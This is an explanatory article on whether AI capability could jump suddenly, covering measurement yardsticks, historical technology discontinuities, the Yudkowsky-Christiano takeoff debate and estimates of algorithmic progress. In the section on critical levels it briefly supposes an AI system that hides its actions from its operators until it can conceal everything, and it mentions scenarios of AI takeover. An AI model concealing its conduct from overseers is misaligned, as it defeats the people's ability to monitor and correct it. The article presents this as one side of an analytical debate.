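# Sudden Breakthroughs in AI Capability and the Conditions Inside Labs That Could Produce Them

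## What a sudden jump is, and how a frontier lab makes progress

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden gain that puts AI capability well ahead of its previous trend. Researchers have argued for decades about whether to expect one. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's line in its report on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington held in July 2025. Among the participants with strong views, one camp expected AI to take over most AI research quickly and become very advanced, while the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier.

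The dispute is now about what happens inside a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same word for several different events.

### Distance ahead of the trend

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate occur in a single advance. Suppose that an index of AI capability has risen 12 points a year for several years, or one point a month. A company releases a model that is exactly on trend, and two months later it releases another that scores 12 points higher. At the old rate, the score would have risen only 2 points in that time. The other 10 points equal ten months of progress, so the new model is ten months ahead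 of trend.

If the frontier had not moved in the previous ten months, the same 12-point gain would only have brought it back to the trend line. Companies release models at intervals, so every such index rises in steps. A step counts as a jump only if it goes above the trend through the earlier steps.

An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, without a break in the level. If the invented index starts to gain 24 points a year instead of 12, any single model may not surprise anyone, but after a year the frontier will be twelve months ahead of the old trend.

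A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better AI research, which produces better AI, so that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. It requires AI R&D automation, the transfer of AI research and engineering work from people to AI systems. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a loop that runs with no human intervention. In looser use, the term covers AI systems that design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which researchers study with mathematical models.

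The table shows the invented index over two years under each pattern. In the last row, the rate of progress is assumed to double every six months.

| Pattern | Start | Month 2 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 102 | 112 | 124 |
| Jump, then the old rate | 100 | 112 | 122 | 134 |
| Acceleration to twice the old rate | 100 | 104 | 124 | 148 |
| Software intelligence explosion | 100 | 102 | 126 | 230 |

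After two months only the jump stands out. After a year the acceleration and the explosion are two points apart, and both have overtaken the jump. An observer who took a single reading at that date could not tell which of the three had happened without earlier readings as well. The explosion has no break in it, and would look like a jump only to someone who saw just the start and the end. The public is in roughly that position when a lab keeps its models to itself.

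AI can suddenly become useful for a job without any change in the trend of its underlying capability. Take a job of 50 steps in which any one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. An employer who needs nine successes in ten will find every model useless for years and then, within one or two releases, will hand over the job. The change will seem sudden to the employer but not to developers who track errors per step. Reports that AI "suddenly" became able to do some kind of work often describe this effect, so they are weak evidence of a jump in the underlying capability.

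Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, drew another distinction that cuts across these. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Under "sudden emergence", AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a leap produces an extremely capable one. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*, an entry in an online reference wiki, calls this a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it. Under "explosive aftermath", the leap comes after the first highly capable system exists, when AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence, far beyond any human. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* adds that people who talk of a "hard takeoff" often leave unclear which of the two they mean.

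Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath could each happen without the other. A new method might suddenly produce an advanced system, after which each further gain is slow and costly. Or AI might improve steadily until it can do all of the research on its successors, and only then start improving much faster. The two ideas also rest on different arguments. Past inventions that far outperformed their predecessors bear mainly on sudden emergence, while models in which research speeds up further research bear mainly on explosive aftermath.

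### The yardstick problem

Plotting this trend requires a scale, but AI capability has no natural unit. Researchers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. Scores distinguish models only in the middle of that range, because models of different ability can all score near 0% on a test that is too hard for them, or near 100% on one that is too easy.

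If capability rises by the same amount each year and the test score follows an S-shaped curve, the yearly scores might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises by 10 points between the first and second years, then by 38 between the second and third, which looks like almost four years of progress in one. Between the fourth and fifth years it rises by only 10 points, so progress seems to have collapsed. Both the jump and the slowdown come from the shape of the test's scoring curve.

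Capability indexes are an attempt to repair this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided that other models link their tests, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers.

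The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale using one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, often written AECI. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

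The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but stretching or shifting the invented index evenly would still put the new model ten months ahead. The spacing between scores is less certain. The claim that 100 to 110 is the same distance as 140 to 150 depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and roughly fits the data. Another S-shaped curve could fit about as well and space the models somewhat differently. They also say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A lab that concentrates on coding can therefore produce what looks like a jump on coding tests, with little change on other tests.

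The scores also contain ordinary noise. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with an uncertainty range of 159.3 to 165.8. It puts GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.7, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. On an index that rose 12 points a year, an error of three points would equal three months of progress.

The other yardstick in common use has a unit that anyone can understand. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built it at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading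 strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all, and the typical time of the successful ones became the length of the task. (For some tasks the researchers had to estimate it.) Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. As tasks get longer, a model's success rate falls, and Kwa and colleagues drew a logistic curve through the results:

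probability of success = σ(β (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. One could not safely hand over tasks of these lengths, since horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, and models did worse on "messier" tasks, where feedback is unclear or the model has to look for information.

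Minutes are a real unit, but the number of minutes a task takes depends on who does it. When METR gave repairs from its own software to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Using a real unit also does not settle whether to measure progress in hours or in doublings. Suppose the horizon is one hour, then two, four and eight in successive years. Eight hours comes a year early if we expected the previous year's gain of two hours to repeat, but exactly on time if we expected the horizon to keep doubling. An exponential trend plotted in hours looks like a new jump each time, because every doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined.

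Doublings are the better choice, though they do not all represent the same gain in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data after the suite had grown to 228 tasks. METR had assumed that difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found a curve that is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that made the easier move overnight would gain more than three doublings on METR's chart, but much of that gain would be an artefact of the scale.

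The two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, if the frontier score rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the time horizon multiplies by 7.6 each year. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other, and neither is more correct. Because both methods fit the same kind of S-curve to test results, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

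A change in slope on a fixed scale is easier to defend than a statement about how large a step "really" was. In tests on artificial data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, although they simulated only a single clean break. The best evidence for a single large step is that it shows up on several measures built in different ways, including some that people care about for their own sake. AI Impacts limits its claims to metrics that are "natural and desirable". Deciding which metrics qualify is partly a matter of judgement, but the restriction is a sensible guard against choosing a metric after seeing the data.

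### From an idea to a released model

Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. In practice the roles overlap, and a single improvement involves both.

A researcher might have a hunch that a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training changes, would work better than the current one. To test it, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in the rule and compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. If the new rule reaches the same accuracy with 10% less computation, the lab has made algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less computing or more capability from the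 same computing. This raises the lab's effective compute, its physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, by a factor of about 1.11.

Many changes that help small models don't help large ones, so the team repeats the comparison at several increasing sizes and extrapolates the trend to larger models. This is possible because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as its size, training data and training computation grow. The rule becomes a candidate for the next large model if the 10% saving holds from one size to the next. If the saving shrinks, the team drops the rule with little loss to the lab.

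The main training run then combines the accumulated candidates into a model. It uses a large share of a lab's chips for weeks or months, so the lab settles most of the recipe beforehand, and an idea that arrives late may have to wait for the next run. Outsiders see one new model, even though it may combine many separate improvements. Ten independent savings of 10%, for example, cut the computation needed to about 35% of what it was, almost tripling efficiency. If earlier models combined improvements of the same total size, the new model would not be a jump, because the trend already includes gains that large.

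After the main training run, a model is good at continuing text but not yet reliable at carrying out tasks. Much of that reliability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come in "environments", simulated workplaces with a built-in way of checking the result. An employee of a frontier lab told the workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than one person could write. A lab can repeat this stage on an existing model, so capability can rise between main runs.

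Staff often work with the new model before the public can, so the model produced by one round of research helps with the next. As of November 2026, according to AISI, agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments inside AI companies. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Release comes last, so the model first appears on a public chart long after the hunch about the parameter rule.

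How much work a lab can take through this sequence depends on its researchers, data and computing power. Researchers matter especially for their research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. The data ranges from human text to environments for reinforcement learning. The lab has to divide its computing power between experiment compute for testing ideas, training compute for the main run, serving paying customers, and running the agents that help with the research, which take a growing share. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. If agents take over most of the coding, the lab will have more experiments ready to run but no additional chips to run them on.

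## What past technologies and human evolution suggest about sudden jumps

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress so that it can compare AI with older technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 historical trends, from the height of the tallest building to the power of explosives. If large jumps are rare in such records, anyone who predicts one in AI has to show why AI is different, but if they are common, no special explanation is needed.

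According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. They pursued those of the roughly ninety suggestions for which they could find data, so the trends they studied are not a random sample.

For each new record in a trend, the researchers estimated how fast the metric had been improving, usually as a straight line or an exponential. They then calculated how many years the gain would have taken at that rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed. The same calculation put the invented index ten months ahead of trend. The study ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of a century or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure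 from it.

The team found 88 jumps of more than ten years, which came from 63 events. Ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust. These are five of them:

| Year | Advance | What it improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
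| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most famous case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But a rough cost comparison gives no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of building an early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including the whole programme. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, although that price leaves out the rest of a conventional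 bomb.

The first transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in ships. But early aeroplanes could not fly that far, so they got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, they could make the crossing, and the first one was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

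The measured size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and Grace puts the jump at only 11 to 13 years against a curve that allows for this. The same problem would arise with AI if its progress were already accelerating.

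### What the count is worth for AI

Averaged over the trends, the chance of a large, robust jump was about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade. Yet such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the trends. The two figures are so far apart because many of the records cover centuries in which little happened. The share of progress is the better guide for a field that is moving fast.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It calls its own rate a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, used a less selective sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that a third of these would hold up under a closer look, or four in 50, and suspected that even this was too many.

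The ten-year cutoff is a bigger problem. It suits bridges and ships, but AI progresses too fast for it. At the rate used in the earlier conversion from capability scores to time horizons, a 7.6-fold rise per year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would turn a one-hour horizon into one of about 640 million hours. A one-year jump would take it from one hour to nearly eight. That would matter a great deal to employers and rival companies, but the study would not have counted it.

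This also limits what one can conclude from the two AI trends in the collection, neither of which had a jump of ten years. Chess programs were once four or five years ahead of trend. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of trend, but that trend was based on only two years of data. So the study is good evidence that century-sized leaps are unusual, but it provides little evidence about leaps of one or two years.

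Grace also found more jumps in some kinds of metric than in others, with an average of 4.6 per trend in "product features", such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in everything else. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives one plausible reason: people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. If so, we should expect more jumps on individual AI tests than in AI's overall usefulness for paid work. But nobody had been working towards the nuclear bomb in small steps, because a few years before it was built most physicists did not think it possible. If a principle as important as the one behind the bomb remains undiscovered in AI, the usual search for small improvements would not make its arrival gradual.

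Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a lab that sees a jump should not assume that the old rate will resume.

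### Apes and humans

The best-known argument for a jump in AI comes from biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defends it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long written debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and their brains share most of their machinery, including perception, memory for events and the learning of skills.
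2. Humans build nuclear power stations and fly to the Moon. Chimpanzees do not do these things even badly.
3. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it kept the ones that helped our ancestors to chip hand axes and outwit one another. It never rewarded skill at nuclear physics.
4. A fairly small change to an ape's brain therefore opened up a huge number of new fields at once.
5. Changes of this kind must then be possible in the design of minds, and AI developers may come across one.

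Christiano had replied to this argument in a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes and answers in the debate. He argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that the ability to do science was a side effect. Chimpanzees are nearly useless as engineers because evolution never selected them for engineering. When people build a technology, the qualities they aim for tend to improve steadily, while the ones they ignore can change abruptly. AI developers aim for usefulness at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts' finding about product features fits this reply, although none of the trends it studied closely resembles the evolution of a brain.

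Others doubt premise 4. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to language, which lets groups share what they discover. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* develops a similar idea. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, so the next generation inherits little besides genes. Once humans began to pass on their learning as culture, knowledge could build up much faster than genes change. If this explains the leap, it came from removing an obstacle that AI does not face to the same degree, because a company can copy everything a trained model has learned.

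Yudkowsky answers that a difference between evolution and engineering shows only that AI *could* develop more smoothly, and that the human case is still evidence that small changes with enormous effects exist. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* grants this but asks whether AI developers would fail to find such changes until late. Evolution was not looking for them, whereas thousands of researchers who test every promising idea for usefulness probably would find most of them early, while their systems were still weak. Researchers might miss an idea that helps large models a great deal but small ones not at all, since labs usually try ideas on small models first.

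In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo criticised Christiano's reply but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff as a result. A small shift seems about right, because human evolution is a single case, which can show that a leap is possible but not how likely one is.

### Critical levels

*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* makes a second argument, which does not require any single change to be large. It argues that the ability to generalise, meaning to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar problems, grows unevenly, so a small effort sometimes brings a large gain. Its other premise is that rapid self-improvement begins once machines can generalise well enough. It concludes that a modest research project has a good chance of carrying AI past that point without much warning.

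Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a nuclear pile, an early form of reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, but grows if they lead to 1,001. After 10,000 generations, a pile with the lower rate has less than a ten-thousandth as many neutrons as it began with, and one with the higher rate has about 22,000 times as many, though the two piles hardly differ in design. In the same way, an AI system whose improvements each lead to slightly less than one further improvement would soon stall, while a slightly better one would keep going. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy has nothing to do with the jump in the power of bombs, which AI Impacts attributes to the far greater energy of nuclear reactions compared with chemical ones.

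The evidence that AI abilities grow unevenly is weaker than it first looked. *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* cites "grokking", in which a neural network that has only memorised its examples seems to learn the general rule suddenly. A critic replied that the published graphs show time on a logarithmic scale, which makes a gradual change look sudden, and that most of the abrupt gains in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, disappear under finer scoring. The post's author remained undecided on both points but was probably persuaded by the critic's view of culture's role in human evolution.

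A critical level could also lie in the outside world. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the first such guns would be so expensive. The example assumes that manufacturers know the critical speed, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for AI, so companies cannot direct their spending in this way. Yudkowsky adds a case in which the level affects behaviour. An AI system that can hide 95% of what it does has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide everything may act, so its operators would see little change until it reached that level.

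Christiano accepts that AI will at some point do most of the work of improving AI, but thinks this will happen gradually. Suppose that human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year and AI systems contribute 0.1, and that the AI contribution doubles every year. The yearly total goes from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. AI overtakes the humans in the final year, and the total grows faster each year without a sudden jump. Christiano expects that when AI systems overtake humans, their impact will take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Later doublings might take six months, then three.

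Christiano says that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the mediocre one may come only a month or even an hour earlier, so they disagree about how long the mediocre stage will last. The nuclear pile analogy doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it shows what happens on either side of a critical level but not how fast AI research would move through it.

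### Unused hardware and data

An "overhang" is a stock of some resource, such as chips or data, that cannot yet be put to full use because something else is missing. The argument is that the stock grows while the lack of it limits AI, and that once someone finds the missing piece, a new system can use the whole stock immediately, so gains that would have taken years arrive together. Aeroplanes before 1919 were in a similar position, since they had plenty of speed but could not use it on the Atlantic route until they had the range.

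Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which a team finally assembles a working general intelligence. Human brains cannot be made much larger, but the team can run its system on 100 times as many chips, with some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The enlarged system then has more brainpower than went into designing it, and can design a better one. AI Impacts describes a related argument that whoever finds the right design would have enough chips to run a huge number of copies. Finding the design probably takes much more computing than training one system, and training takes much more than running it.

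AI Impacts does not find this persuasive. A better music player can also be copied to millions of computers overnight, but those computers already have a player that is nearly as good. Copying does little to enlarge a jump unless the new program is already far better than the old one. A similar argument applies to chips. If adding hardware brings large gains, companies will already have added it, leaving little unused when the new design arrives.

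Christiano argues that if a company could spend a certain sum on training an AI that could take over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on one that would merely transform it, and earned enormous profits. This assumes that half the money buys a large part of the value. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption because he thinks the cheaper system may fall below a critical level of capability. The overhang argument therefore depends on the other arguments, because it requires a missing piece that is worth little until it is complete. The existence of many idle chips does not show that there is such a piece.

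### Whether a weaker version comes first

All of these replies rest on Christiano's general claim that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it comes first and already has much of the effect. In the 2018 essay he applied this to the economy, predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the present doubling time as about 25 years. What Christiano calls a "slow" takeoff is therefore an acceleration rather than a jump, but it would still be by far the fastest growth in history.

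Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He has two reasons for doubting that four years of rapid growth will come first. One is that a design with 95% of the right ideas may have almost none of the effect. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed. The other is that laws and bureaucracy will keep useful AI out of much of the economy. This second reason concerns adoption, so output could stay flat while AI capability rose steadily.

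The Wright brothers' aeroplane fits both accounts. Powered flight had a threshold below which machines could not take off. But the first aeroplane was so slow and short-ranged that it disrupted nothing, and flight speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It is therefore useful to ask how good a new technology is when it first works. In the 2021 debate, Christiano predicted that AI systems would work somewhat before they became a very big deal, and then improve gradually.

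In his software example, he expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming, well before any takeover. Agents now write code and run experiments inside AI companies, so this part of the prediction has come true. This does not settle the argument, because Yudkowsky also allowed for useful coding tools before the critical level, and his firmest predictions are about what happens after it.

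Whether a technology improves suddenly depends a lot on how hard people have already been trying to improve it. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano suspects that Go programs improved about as fast as one would expect when a large, well-funded team takes over from lone programmers. He agrees that funding can bring quick progress on neglected problems. But he expects that by the time AI becomes transformative, companies will have spent trillions of dollars on it, leaving few easy gains for any one of them to find. His argument is good for methods that everybody is already trying to improve, but weaker for a method that nobody has thought of.

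### Many small tools

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, goes further than Christiano. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy" enough for one small project to race ahead of everyone else, because most progress comes from many modest improvements made in many places. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things reliably in a complicated environment. If intelligence in general is like this, improving it means improving many things rather than one.

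*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that within a few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade, after which it may double every few months. But he doubts that this transition would begin inside one organisation. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he names three conditions for it to start that way: an advance has to be very large, improve abilities across the board, and stay secret for a long time within one project. He says that each condition is rare and that all three together are rarer still.

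How rarely an advance is large, broad and secret depends on the field. New frontier AI models already improve abilities across the board, so for the companies that make them, only the size and secrecy of an advance remain in doubt. Hanson also discusses a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as translation and image recognition, often from different firms. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that in deep learning, one system trained on a whole task tends to outperform one that people assemble from parts.

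Since then, single language models have taken over a wide range of tasks that once needed separate programs. This counts against Drexler's picture more than Hanson's, because a single model's abilities can still come from hundreds of small improvements in data, training and hardware. A company would pull far ahead only if a few improvements were very large and its rivals could not quickly find or copy them.

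## How large single algorithmic advances have been

A learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet could give a company such a lead. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, makes the fullest recent case for expecting one. Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about the safety of future AI, thinks a small team could find the missing idea and go from unimpressive systems to superintelligence within two years.

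Byrnes believes that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. He thinks this algorithm must be fairly simple, because the design of the whole brain has to fit into a small genome. Humans used that one algorithm to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so, he argues, at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Byrnes also thinks that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In his view they will never, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

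Byrnes's prediction of a jump rests on two guesses. The first is that a system with the right algorithm could learn to perform at human level on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. The second is that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games without human examples. Most of the work would then go into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond it would take little more. This would be what Garfinkel calls sudden emergence, and it would not require AI systems to improve themselves.

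Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but points out that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could both have been invented years earlier. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. If AI systems can do much more than that, the missing algorithm may well come from the labs that run the most of them rather than from an obscure team.

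One reader of the essay objected that several rivals to the design behind today's LLMs match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the rivals may all share the limits of the same general approach. A third doubted that a simple core could quickly be turned into working algorithms. Byrnes answers that, for there to be a delay, something specific would have to let the new systems do impressive things but keep them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think what that would be. The history of LLMs suggests that one possible cause is a need for more computing power, since the best ideas so far have needed ever more of it to show their full value.

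### Estimating the rate of progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation it took to reach the same capability at different dates. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's recent model nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), Byrnes attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of 100 for better software and data, or an improvement of 1.9 times a year over seven years.

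An early estimate used many more models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

prediction error = A / (N e^(at))^α + B / (D e^(bt))^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the date in years. The exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as models and datasets grow. The rates *a* and *b* set how much more effective each parameter and each word of text becomes every year as methods improve. In the best-fitting version, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the saving is 22,000-fold. The researchers did not observe a saving that large directly, and they warned that methods that help large models might do little for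 small ones.

Later estimates range more widely. In the 2025 paper on the capability index, Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. They found yearly savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. In a 2026 newsletter post, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, collected estimates with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. His own best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that the yearly rate of these savings is the largest source of uncertainty about whether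 a software intelligence explosion would occur.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training computation secret, so a trend may be based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If savings continued at that rate for a year, they would multiply to more than 200 million-fold. Fitting a formula to many models avoids such implausible results but requires stronger assumptions. The 2024 formula, for example, treats all labs as equally good at any given date. According to Anson Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

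The studies also measure different things. Some track only how well a model predicts text, while others use benchmark scores, which also reflect better training data and some of the training done after the main run.

Data may matter more than algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each to represent every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and moving to the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

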